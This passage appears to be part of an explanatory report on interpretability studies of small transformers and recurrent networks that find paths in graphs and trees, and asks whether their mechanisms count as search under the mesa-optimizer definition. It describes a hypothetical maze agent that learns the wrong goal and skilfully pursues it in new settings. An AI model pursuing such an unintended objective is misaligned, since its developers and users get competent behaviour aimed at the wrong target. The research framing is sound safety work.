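# Search-like mechanisms in trained networks that match no textbook algorithm

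## Search, optimization and the mesa-optimizer definition

Search, in computer science, means finding a solution to a problem by working through possible ones, such as routes across a map, moves in a puzzle or steps of a proof. Programmers have written search procedures by hand since the 1940s, and artificial intelligence textbooks describe the main ones. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic (the weights) until the outputs come out right, so nobody writes the steps in between. Researchers who take trained networks apart have found several that solve path-finding problems, puzzles or games with internal procedures that function as search but match no textbook method. Whether to call these procedures search matters to people who work on AI safety, because *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*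 (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses internal search to define a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself optimizes for something.

One network of this kind finds shortest paths. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small, two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each problem listed the edges of a graph (a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges) and named a start and a target. The network had to write out a shortest path between them, one vertex at a time. The graphs had three to ten vertices. On test graphs not seen in training, the network got 99.42% of the problems right.

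The team then looked inside the network for dynamic programming, the textbook method of building shortest distances from stored partial answers, and found no sign of it. Instead, the first layer gives every edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are near each other in the graph tend to be near each other too. The second layer picks out the edges that touch the current vertex and the edges that touch the target, and the network moves in the direction that leaves the smallest gap. These positions correlate strongly with ones that can be computed directly. In that computation, each edge of the graph becomes a point, two points are connected when their edges share a vertex, and the eigenvectors of the matrix recording these connections serve as coordinates. Cohen and colleagues wrote this method as an ordinary program with no network in it, called it Spectral Line Navigation,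 and solved 99.32% of the test problems. As far as they know, it was new as a path-finding algorithm, though earlier work on the insides of networks had found similar ideas. The program and the network have nearly equal scores, but that doesn't prove they compute the same thing. The evidence for that is the correlation between the two sets of positions and which edges the second layer picks out.

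Did the network search for its path? That is hard to answer without first looking at what the textbook methods do.

### Four textbook methods on one small graph

An example graph has eight vertices, A to H, with one-way edges. A leads to B and C. B leads to D and E, C leads to F, and E leads to G. F and G both lead to H, and D is a dead end. The task is to get from A to H, either by A–C–F–H, which has three edges, or by A–B–E–G–H, which has four.

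Breadth-first and depth-first search are the same program except for one line. The version in *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a page from the online AI textbook at artint.info, keeps a frontier of states it has reached but not yet expanded, each stored with the path that led there. The program removes one path from the frontier and checks whether it ends at the goal. If not, it adds every path that extends the removed one by one edge, then repeats. The line that chooses which path to remove defines the search strategy.

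Breadth-first search removes the oldest path from the frontier. Starting at A, it adds A–B and A–C. It expands both, which adds A–B–D, A–B–E and A–C–F, and it tests those before any path with three edges. The eighth path it removes is A–C–F–H, which ends at the goal. It always removes shorter paths first, so no route to the goal has fewer edges.

Depth-first search removes the newest path. If it tries neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes to B and then D, finds no way on, backs up to E and continues through G to H. It returns A–B–E–G–H after removing six paths, without expanding C. This path is one edge longer than necessary, but the search has to store only its current path and the branches off it.

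Bidirectional search starts from both ends. One step forward from A reaches B and C, and one step backward from H reaches F and G. A second step forward reaches D, E and F. Since the backward search has already reached F, the procedure joins A–C–F to F–H. This saves almost nothing on eight vertices, but the saving grows quickly with the distance to the goal. artint.info's *Search Refinements* estimates that if each vertex has b ways on and the goal is k steps away, a breadth-first search takes time proportional to b^k, while two searches of half the length take time proportional to 2b^(k/2). For b = 10 and k = 6, these come to one million and two thousand. The two frontiers have to meet, however, and two depth-first searches would most likely miss each other.

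Value iteration has no frontier at all. It is a form of dynamic programming, and it keeps a table with one number for every state, an estimate of how good it is to be there. artint.info's *Decision Processes* has the general rule, which allows for moves that sometimes go wrong. When every move goes where it should, the rule for refreshing the table comes down to this:

new V(s) = the largest value, over the moves a available in s, of R(s, a) + γ × old V(s′)

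s′ is the state that the move leads to, R(s, a) is the reward for the move, and γ is a discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this example, the step into H earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The run ends at H, so H's value stays at 0.

| Vertex | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
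| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fourth sweep changes nothing. At A, moving to C is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and moving to B is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the best first move is to C, and the best route continues through F to H. The value of the goal has spread backward one edge per sweep to every vertex that can reach H, including B, E and G, which are not on that route.

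All four methods have states (the vertices), transitions (the edges) and candidates, which are possible answers that the procedure represents before it settles on one. The candidates are whole paths in the frontier methods and single moves from each state in value iteration. Each method also stores its work in progress in a frontier or a table, and decides using a yes-or-no goal test or a score. Spectral Line Navigation has vertices, edges and a score that ranks the next few edges. But it has no frontier, holds no path except the one it is writing, and is greedy, meaning that it never reverses its choice of a vertex.

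### What a network can compute in one pass

The textbook programs all contain a loop that runs until the job is done, but a transformer has no such loop. Its input is a row of tokens (words, or here the labels of vertices), and each position in the row holds a list of numbers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw in information from other positions, with an attention weight that sets how much comes from each, and then a small calculation updates every position separately. One run from the first layer to the last is a forward pass. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, so a two-layer transformer performs two rounds of these updates regardless of the graph's size. Each layer also has its own learned weights, so a rule learned in layer 2 is not available in layer 5 unless training puts it there too.

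Within a layer, though, a transformer processes every position in parallel, so it can do a lot in a few layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which vertices are connected in any graph whose diameter, the distance between the two vertices furthest apart, is at most 3^L. Six layers are enough for a diameter of 729. The method takes powers of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices. The k-th power counts the routes of exactly k edges between each pair of vertices. Multiplying powers together therefore covers long distances in few steps for all pairs at once, though no textbook would teach it as a way to find a path between two given vertices.

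Training may not find an algorithm that a network is able to compute. In the same work, training on graphs within the network's capacity pushed it towards this exact method. Training on graphs beyond its capacity pushed it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each vertex has, which often gives the right answer without working the problem through. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a six-layer transformer learned a procedure similar in spirit to the exact method, which grows a set of reachable vertices around every vertex in parallel.

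A transformer can perform more serial steps by generating text. Each token requires a new forward pass that takes all the preceding text as input, so a long chain of intermediate text can serve as the loop. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search in this form, since moving forward, remembering visited nodes and backtracking can all be written out naturally. The steps of such a search are visible in the text, so the puzzling cases are those where the search happens within a single forward pass.

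Recurrent networks come closer to having a loop of their own. They apply the same weights at every step and carry a hidden state, a block of stored numbers, from each step to the next, so they can reuse a learned rule for as many steps as the run lasts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which a bad push can be impossible to undo. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it extra steps of computation before it commits to a push. The team showed that training rewards this behavior.

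### Looking inside

Most of the evidence about these procedures comes from a few techniques that all work on activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activations at the position for vertex F across the eight-vertex graph and many similar graphs, then train a probe to predict whether F leads to the goal. If the probe succeeds on new graphs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

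Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the network on the original graph, where the correct first move from A is to C, and on a copy without the edge from F to H, where the correct first move is to B. The experimenter then repeats the first run with a single activation replaced by its value from the second. If the answer changes from C to B, the choice depends on something that activation carries.

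Ablation is a cruder method that removes an activation, or sets it to zero, and checks whether the output gets worse. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* set each attention weight to zero in turn and marked it as important if the network's score for its original answer fell by more than a chosen threshold. The paper also tried raising each weight, because in some layers a position attends strongly to every position except the one the information comes from, a pattern that zeroing alone would miss.

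Patching and ablation show what the output depends on for the inputs the researchers tried. Describing these dependencies as a named algorithm still takes human judgement, and people can disagree about the result.

### Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer because it searches possible weight settings for ones that do better on the training objective. A planning program that predicts where various plans would lead and picks the best is also an optimizer.

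"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, whatever its behaviour looks like from outside. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in the bottle and could be described as maximizing the amount that stays there, but it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible shapes until one held. Ordinary image classifiers are similar, in that training has optimized them to make few errors but they generally don't optimize anything themselves.

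Training might sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the resulting network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they offer as the opposite of "meta". The two optimizers can have different objectives. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects the network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network selects among its possible outputs. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to work in training, and no programmer specifies it.

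Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may navigate competently to the red objects. In the second case, its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze, but the goal of reaching a door has not.

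Gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, but the definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns a network's internal workings. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained why on the podcast AXRP (2021). A network that searches towards an objective and a network that is a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on every training example and differently on new ones, so behaviour in training cannot distinguish them. His example of a probable bundle was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but he guessed that it had no very coherent objective inside. Daniel Filan, the host, described a program that finds the shortest route through a maze, with a variable called my_utility that holds the length of the path and a function called my_maximizer that in fact minimizes it. Hubinger replied that the real objective is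 the one the machinery selects for, and that someone who could read the names but not the workings would get it backwards. Trained networks don't come with such names, which makes "explicitly represented" the hardest phrase in the definition to apply.

The 2019 paper also gives reasons to expect search to appear. One is a toy model. Say that training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of possible policies, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself costs f(x). Training has to spread the remainder across all N situations, while the network can aim its x bits at the one in front of it, so each situation receives

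(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose f(x) is 10x. The network's own optimizing is then worthwhile only if there are more than ten kinds of situation, in which case more of it is always better. Varied tasks, on this account, favour networks that search, while pressure to compute quickly favours heuristics learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that a recurrent network, which can store results and return to them, was more likely to learn search than a network that must finish computing when it gives its answer.

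This was hard to check at the time. "We don't have the ability to really look inside of our models", Hubinger said on AXRP, and he guessed that most trained systems did not have this structure. Researchers now have a fair idea of how a handful of small networks work. One of them plays Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that it extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal, much as a bidirectional search would.

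Whether such a procedure counts as search depends on the task and on how much of the textbook pattern one requires. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* treats genuine search as largely unnecessary on a tree, where at most one path joins any two vertices, so a network that solves trees perfectly may not have needed to search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed.

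The label may not matter to the argument about mesa-optimizers. The red-seeking agent is worrying because it can skilfully pursue the wrong thing in a maze it has never seen, and the 2019 paper leaves open, in a footnote, whether search is necessary or sufficient for that kind of coherence. If a network could do the same by a procedure that nobody would call search, the definition would exclude a network that is worrying for the same reason.

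## Backward chaining in a transformer that finds paths in trees

A tree is a graph in which one vertex, the root, has no parent and every other vertex has exactly one. A vertex without children is a leaf. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and worked out most of what each layer does. The network follows a procedure that works on trees that weren't in its training data, but there is a good argument that the procedure isn't search.

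Each tree had 16 vertices, numbered 0 to 15, with at most two children per vertex. The prompt listed the 15 edges, then the goal, which was always a leaf, and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal one vertex at a time. It had about 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with a single attention head (a unit of attention with its own learned weights), while most transformers have several per layer. The training set contained 150,000 random trees, each with its edges in shuffled order. On 15,000 new trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time. More than 10^17 such trees exist, so memorizing the training set could not have produced this score.

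The first move is usually the hardest. The correct child of the root depends on where the goal lies, perhaps ten levels further down, and the network has to identify that child in one forward pass.

### Climbing from the goal

The network starts at the goal and works up the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining, after the method in symbolic AI.

Each edge takes up two tokens in the prompt, the parent and then the child. The attention head in layer 1 copies the parent's label to the child's token, so one position holds the whole edge. The same head copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the network produces its next vertex.

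From layer 2 on, the heads act as "deduction heads." A deduction head takes the vertex that the last position has reached, finds the edge that has this vertex as its child, and copies in the parent, one step up the tree. Language models contain similar "induction heads." If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head copies B. A deduction head does the reverse, matching B and copying A. Five layers can do this, so the model can climb at most five edges this way.

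One of the paper's example trees has the root 10 and the goal 9. Its edges include 10→3, 10→14, 3→7, 3→1, 1→15 and 15→9, and the correct path is 10–3–1–15–9. In the first forward pass, the last position collects these vertices:

| Layer | Vertex added at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9, the goal |
| 2 | 15, the parent of 9 |
| 3 | 1, the parent of 15 |
| 4 | 3, the parent of 1 |
| 5 | 10, the parent of 3 and the current vertex |
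| 6 | none |

Each layer adds to the numbers at a position without erasing the earlier ones, so by layer 5 the last position holds the whole chain from 9 to 10. The vertex just below 10 on that chain is 3, so the network outputs 3. It then runs again with 3 as the current vertex, and the climb is one edge shorter. The head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head here, because the climb has already reached 10.

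### When the goal is too far away

Another of the paper's trees has the root 12, whose children are 14 and 10. Node 14 starts a single chain, 14–6–9–2–3, and node 10 starts a longer one, 10–0–8–1–5–11–7–4–13–15. The goal is 15, ten edges from the root. Five steps up from 15 lead only halfway, to 5, and nothing the last position has collected by then helps it choose between 14 and 10.

The network handles such cases by climbing the tree from several places at once. Some tokens in the prompt carry nothing it still needs, such as the commas between edges and the parent labels that layer 1 has copied elsewhere. The network uses some of these positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, as working memory. In layer 1 a register token receives the label of some vertex in the tree. In the following layers the deduction heads climb from that vertex just as they climb from the goal,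 so each register token ends up with a short stretch of path. The last position can then copy in a stretch that overlaps with its own and move up several levels in one layer.

Suppose that on this tree one register token starts from 7 and another from 1. After layer 4, each has climbed three edges:

| Position | Stretch of path after layer 4 |
|---|---|
| Last position | 15, 13, 4, 7 |
| Register token starting from 7 | 7, 11, 5, 1 |
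| Register token starting from 1 | 1, 8, 0, 10 |

The stretches join at nodes 7 and 1. If the last position copies one of them in layer 5 and the other in layer 6, its chain runs from 15 to 10, the correct child of the root, and six layers have covered nine edges.

The register tokens don't always start from such convenient places. They come before the goal in the prompt, and attention in this kind of transformer draws only on earlier positions, so they can't use the goal to select a starting vertex. Brinkmann and colleagues checked which vertices they start from in 1,000 trees. A given position mostly started from the same label every time. Position 36, for example, usually started from the vertex numbered 6, or from another if 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Since each tree is numbered at random, a fixed label is an arbitrary place in the tree, so some of the stored stretches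 are useless. On the tree above, a register token that started from 2 would collect 2, 9, 6 and 14, which all lie on the wrong branch.

If the climb and the stored stretches both fall short, the network has a fallback that looks one step ahead. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current vertex. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child as the next output and raises the score of its parent, and each vertex already on the path lowers its own score. These effects roughly cancel for most vertices, because a typical vertex is the child of one edge and the parent of another. Leaves end up with lower scores because they are children but never parents. Children of the current vertex end up with higher scores if they have children of their own, because the heads skip the edge that would have lowered their scores.

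At the root 12 of the long example, the edge 14→6 raises the score of 14 and the edge 10→0 raises the score of 10. The scores of the leaves 3 and 15 fall, and the other scores stay about the same. The fallback has narrowed the options to the two legal moves, but it gives them the same score, so the choice between them has to depend on something else. The fallback does better when one child is a leaf, which happens often on long paths because they use most of the 16 vertices and few remain for side branches.

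### The evidence for each step

Probes support the account of the first layer. Before layer 1, a probe could hardly tell from a child's token which edge it belonged to. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.11 out of 1, and after layer 1 it was 1.00. The score for reading the goal from the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report by two of the same researchers, used activation patching and found signs of the same copying step in a network of the same shape. Changing the goal's own token before the first layer had a large effect on the choice of branch, but changing it afterwards had little, presumably because the first layer had already copied the goal to where the network needed it.

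The climb itself went through a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Activation patching looks for a change in the answer. Causal scrubbing instead swaps in an activation that should mean the same thing if the researchers have understood it, and checks that the output stays the same. According to the backward-chaining account, the head in layer 4 supplies the vertex three edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same vertex in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues made this swap for the head in each layer and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

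recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A swap that doesn't change the loss recovers 100%, and one that makes the network worse than uniform guessing gives a negative number.

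For paths of up to five edges, the swaps recovered close to 100%. For longer paths, this was still mostly true of the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. This is good evidence that the last two layers do something besides climbing when the goal is far away, but it doesn't show what.

Two experiments suggest that the transformer merges stored stretches of path. In the first, a probe was trained to read a register token's stretch from the token's activations after layer 4, and it scored 92.82 out of 100. The probe's "correct" answers came from the attention patterns, which are close to all-or-nothing and so indicate which vertices each register token had collected. The score therefore shows that the register tokens hold the vertices that the attention patterns suggest.

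In the second experiment, the team tested whether the network uses what the register tokens hold. At vertices with more than one child, where the network had to choose, the team replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but beyond five it substantially affected the choice of the next vertex. The effect appears just where the five-edge climb runs out, which is hard to explain unless the network falls back on what the register tokens have stored. The team says the one-step look-ahead also influenced the choice on longer paths.

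For the look-ahead, a probe on the last position found nothing about the current vertex's children after layer 4, but it scored 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Scores for whether those children were leaves were similar. The team also repeated the scrubbing test without swapping anything that layers 5 and 6 draw from the edge tokens and register tokens, and recovered most of the performance on paths of every length. This is weaker support than the first scrubbing result. It shows where the last two layers get the information they use on long paths, but it can't confirm the description of what the register tokens and the look-ahead contribute, because the test exempts both from the swap.

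The account has other gaps. The network trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. A token can only draw on what came before it, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found that when an edge's token comes after the edges above it, the token can climb the tree itself, which gives the network another source of stored stretches of path. Listing the leaves first prevents this. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the mechanism to be similar for other orders, with different register tokens, but they call their observations preliminary. Their setup was also simpler than a language model's. The vocabulary used different tokens for a vertex as a parent and as a child, and each layer had only one head to examine. Even so, the calculation that follows attention in each layer made it impractical to trace the later heads directly from their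 weights, so the evidence for them comes from scrubbing.

### A proof that training can find it

One trained network isn't enough to show that gradient descent tends to produce this method. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a result of that kind for a simpler setting in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*. Their transformer has one layer and writes out every step of the path, so it uses more text where the six-layer network uses more layers.

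The easier of their two tasks is to write the path from the goal up to the root. One attention head is enough. At each step the head compares the current vertex with the child end of every edge, gives each edge a weight, and outputs the weighted average of the edges. The matching edge gets a raw score of α and the others get about 0. After the usual softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, the weight on the matching edge in a tree with 15 edges is

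e^α / (e^α + 16)

The 16 is made up of the other 14 edges and two positions for the goal and the root. With α = 2, the matching edge gets about 32% of the weight, and the output mixes many edges. With α = 10, it gets over 99.9%, and the output is nearly a copy of the correct edge, whose parent end is the next vertex. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from zero, keeps raising the scores for matches and keeps the others small. A deduction head makes the same match, but once per layer instead of once per written step.

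Writing the path downwards from the root is harder, because a parent can have several children and the edge list doesn't indicate which one leads to the goal. Their network first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it. On the short example, it would climb from 9 through 15, 1 and 3 to 10, and then go back down. It doesn't have to choose between children on the way down, because each parent has only one child in the path it has just written. The reversal needs a second head, which keeps track of the direction and switches it at the root. Training by gradient descent also produces these separate roles for the two heads, but the proven bound on training time grows faster as the permitted error ε shrinks, roughly as 1/ε^(3/2) compared with 1/ε for the climb alone.

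Both results carry over to trees outside the training set, including trees of other shapes, as long as the labels come from the same pool. In experiments, the error also fell towards zero on 1,024 random trees whose vertices had up to three children, even though the network had trained only on perfect binary trees, where every vertex above the bottom level has exactly two children.

The proof's assumptions are strong, however. Training uses perfect binary trees of a fixed depth. The vectors representing the vertices are orthogonal, every trainable weight starts at zero, and the researchers fix the other weights in advance. For the downward task, the training examples mark which direction each step belongs to. The proof also requires large trees and a small learning rate. The input presents each edge as a single token containing both ends, so the network doesn't have to learn the joining that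 layer 1 performs in Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer. Above all, the proof concerns chaining in written text. It makes a network learning to match a child and copy its parent less surprising, but it leaves open why training stacks this operation through five layers, and it includes nothing corresponding to register tokens.

### Is the climb a search?

The case against calling this search starts from the fact that every vertex in a tree except the root has one parent, so each deduction head has only one edge to find. The climb doesn't require choosing among alternatives, recording visited vertices or backing up, which *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* identifies as the features that make searching a graph harder than following a chain. The frontier never holds more than one vertex. The climb can't loop or reach a dead end, because every upward path in a tree ends at the root,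 where the required path begins.

A depth-first search of the long example that started from the root and tried 14 first would visit 14, 6, 9, 2 and 3 before backing up to 12 and trying 10. Climbing from 15 avoids this detour. The climb resembles finding which top-level folder contains a file by moving to the enclosing folder until there are none left, and few people would call that a search through possible folders. Climbing leaves no alternatives to try, and training built that choice of direction into the weights.

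Symbolic AI programs that use backward chaining usually have to search, because a conclusion may follow from several rules and the program has to try them until it finds one whose conditions it can satisfy. On a tree there is only one rule to try at each step, so the network can chain backward without searching.

The climb also falls outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it has no space of possible outputs and no objective that ranks them. It starts from the goal, and no step compares a better vertex with a worse one. The climb does fit the looser definition used by Sheshadri and colleagues, which covers any iterative procedure that decides which action to take to achieve a goal.

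Register tokens make it less clear whether this mechanism counts as search. At these tokens, the model computes several stretches of path in parallel before the goal is available, and some lie on branches that turn out not to matter. Search typically involves work that may be wasted in this way. At the last position, the model then uses the goal to select the helpful stretches. One could reasonably call the stored stretches candidates, although each is only a fragment of an answer.

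The one-parent argument applies here too, though. If two stored stretches both contain the vertex 7, they must be identical above 7 for as far as both extend. Stretches that join the climb therefore can't lead in different directions, and those on other branches don't join until the branches meet. The last position never has to choose the better of two continuations, so merging looks to me more like a faster way to climb, with part of the work done in advance, than like a search among routes. Merging is still the better candidate for the label "search", since the network has to select from what it has stored.

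The one-step look-ahead is the part of the network that comes closest to ranking alternatives. It scores the possible next vertices side by side and favours some over others, as a search with an evaluation function would. But the score doesn't depend on where the goal is, and its effect is to avoid dead ends.

All of this depends on the graph being a tree. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a transformer with four heads per layer on strongly connected graphs, in which every vertex can reach every other. A vertex in such a graph can have several incoming edges, so tracing back from the goal may mean following several paths at once. The attention patterns in the first three layers looked much like those in the tree network, with one head copying the goal and the next two stepping back along the edges. Other heads attended to edges in both directions, which the team had not seen in the tree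 network. They did not work out how the later layers combine the paths, so it remains open whether the network tracks several routes and chooses between them.

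## Path-merging in a transformer that searches graphs

In a graph that isn't a tree, the path back from the goal can fork, and some branches may begin at vertices that the start can't reach. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained small transformers on such graphs and found that they use what it calls path-merging, in which every vertex collects a growing set of the vertices it can reach. This resembles the merging at register tokens in the tree network, but it happens at every vertex and in layer after layer.

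The graphs have one-way edges and no loops. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and the network outputs a single vertex, the next step on a path between them. In the paper's example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because the other edge from 8 leads to 4 and then to a dead end at 1. A path to the goal always exists, and if there are several, the next vertex on any of them counts as correct.

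The task is also a simple kind of proof search. "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" is an edge from one statement to another, and proving something about Alice means finding a path. When the team replaced the edges with sentences like that one, training went much the same way.

### Three ways to draw a training graph

The paper measures the difficulty of a problem by its look-ahead, the number of steps that the network has to search from the start:

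look-ahead = min( |P|, max |Sᵢ| )

|P| is the length of the path from the start to the goal, and the |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the other paths out of the start that share no further vertex with it. The example above has a look-ahead of 2, because both ways out of vertex 8 run for two edges. The wrong paths matter because the network can answer by elimination. If the goal is nine edges away but every wrong turn hits a dead end within two, two steps are enough to settle on the branch that is left.

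The team generated training graphs in three ways. The "naive" method puts the vertices in a row and gives each one between one and four parents from the vertices before it, most often one. Look-aheads are usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 are "astronomically unlikely". The "star" method puts the start in the centre of several equal chains and the goal at the end of one of them. The "balanced" method also begins with chains of about equal length, but draws the look-ahead evenly from 1 to 20. Chains alone would leave clues, since only the start would have no parent and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra vertices with random parents and children.

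Each network had six layers with one attention head each and, unlike the tree network, could attend to tokens in both directions. Training used 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The table shows the share of correct answers on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | Balanced, look-ahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
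| Star | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The network trained on naive graphs has excellent accuracy until the look-ahead reaches 5, where its accuracy collapses. Accuracy later rises to about 0.5 only because there are fewer branches to choose from. Three chains of 14 edges from a common start need 43 vertices, so from a look-ahead of 14 onwards the graph has room for only two branches, and guessing at random is right half the time.

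### How the sets grow

On the paper's account, the numbers stored at a vertex's token describe a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and copies in the set held there, so that the token now holds both. (The network could equally run the whole thing backwards and store the vertices from which a given vertex is reachable.)

Take a chain of eight edges, 0→1→2→…→8. A breadth-first search from 0 reaches one new vertex per step and needs eight steps. Suppose instead that every vertex begins with itself and its successor, and that all of them merge at once:

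| Vertex | At first | After one merge | After two merges | After three merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–8 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| 4 | 4–5 | 4–6 | 4–8 | 4–8 |

In the third merge, vertex 0 copies from vertex 4, which is at the edge of vertex 0's set and already reaches vertex 8. Three merges have covered a distance of eight steps, and ten would cover a path of 1,024 edges. This speed requires every vertex to build up its own set in the meantime, wherever the start and the goal are, which a breadth-first search would never do.

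The same calculation works with matrices. Let R₀ be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if i = j or if an edge leads from i to j, and 0 elsewhere. Row i is then the set that vertex i holds at first. Multiplying the table by itself gives

(R₀²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (R₀)ᵢₖ (R₀)ₖⱼ

A term in this sum is 1 only if i reaches k and k reaches j, each in at most one edge. The entry is therefore positive exactly when j lies within two edges of i. Writing a 1 for every positive entry gives a new table R₁, and the step can repeat:

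R₁ = [R₀² > 0], R₂ = [R₁² > 0], R₃ = [R₂² > 0]

Rₜ marks every pair of vertices within 2ᵗ edges of each other. On the chain, R₃ has a 1 in all nine columns of row 0. Squaring a matrix uses no frontier and stores no path, so it isn't obvious that it should count as search.

Squaring is a slightly idealized version of path-merging. In the graph with vertices A to H, vertex A's set starts as A, B and C. Squaring combines this set with the sets of both B and C, which adds D, E and F. A single merge copies from only one vertex on the set's boundary, so a merge with B adds D and E but misses F. On a chain, squaring and merging give the same result because the set has only one boundary vertex.

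### Rebuilding the computation from the activations

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* uses a method that works out, for one input at a time, which information moved where. It compares the result with a named procedure only afterwards. With causal scrubbing, the researchers would have had to guess at path-merging first and then test for it.

The method first zeroes or raises each attention weight to find the ones that matter. It starts with the last layer, then searches all the others for weights that strongly affect the answer or the weights already found. For each of these weights, it then tests what in the input makes one token attend to another. An attention weight depends on how well a "query" vector at the receiving token matches a "key" vector at the sending token. The method changes one feature of the input at a time, replacing a vertex's label with an unused label or blanking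 out a position, while holding the attention in earlier layers fixed. If replacing label 5 spoils the match, then one of the two tokens carries information about vertex 5 and the layer uses it.

The reconstruction then runs forwards. Before layer 1, it treats each token as holding only its own label and position. An attention step counts as explained if the two tokens already hold all the information the step depends on, and the receiving token is then treated as holding all of that information. The reconstruction discards steps with no explained route to the output, leaving a diagram of the computation on that one input.

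With six layers and 128 tokens, the paper's formula gives about 98,000 forward passes for each feature tested on each input, so the method suits only small networks.

The team applied the method to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each of 20 kinds of problem. An input counted as explained if every vertex on the path from start to goal fed into the answer through an unbroken series of merges. The method explained 92% to 99% of inputs for the network trained on balanced graphs, depending on the kind of problem, and never more than 5% for an untrained network with random weights. The untrained control matters because a method with this many steps and several hand-set thresholds might find merges in any network.

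The check is weaker than these percentages suggest. It found path-merging in 88% of problems with a look-ahead of 5 for the network trained on naive graphs, which got only 26% of such problems right. For the network trained on look-aheads up to 12, it found path-merging in 84% of problems with a look-ahead of 19, where the answers were no better than a coin toss. So the merges can connect the whole correct path to the output without determining the network's answer. The method also discards any attention step that is neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal, so it reveals little about what else the network does. The paper allows that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside path-merging on some inputs.

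### Merges that stop short

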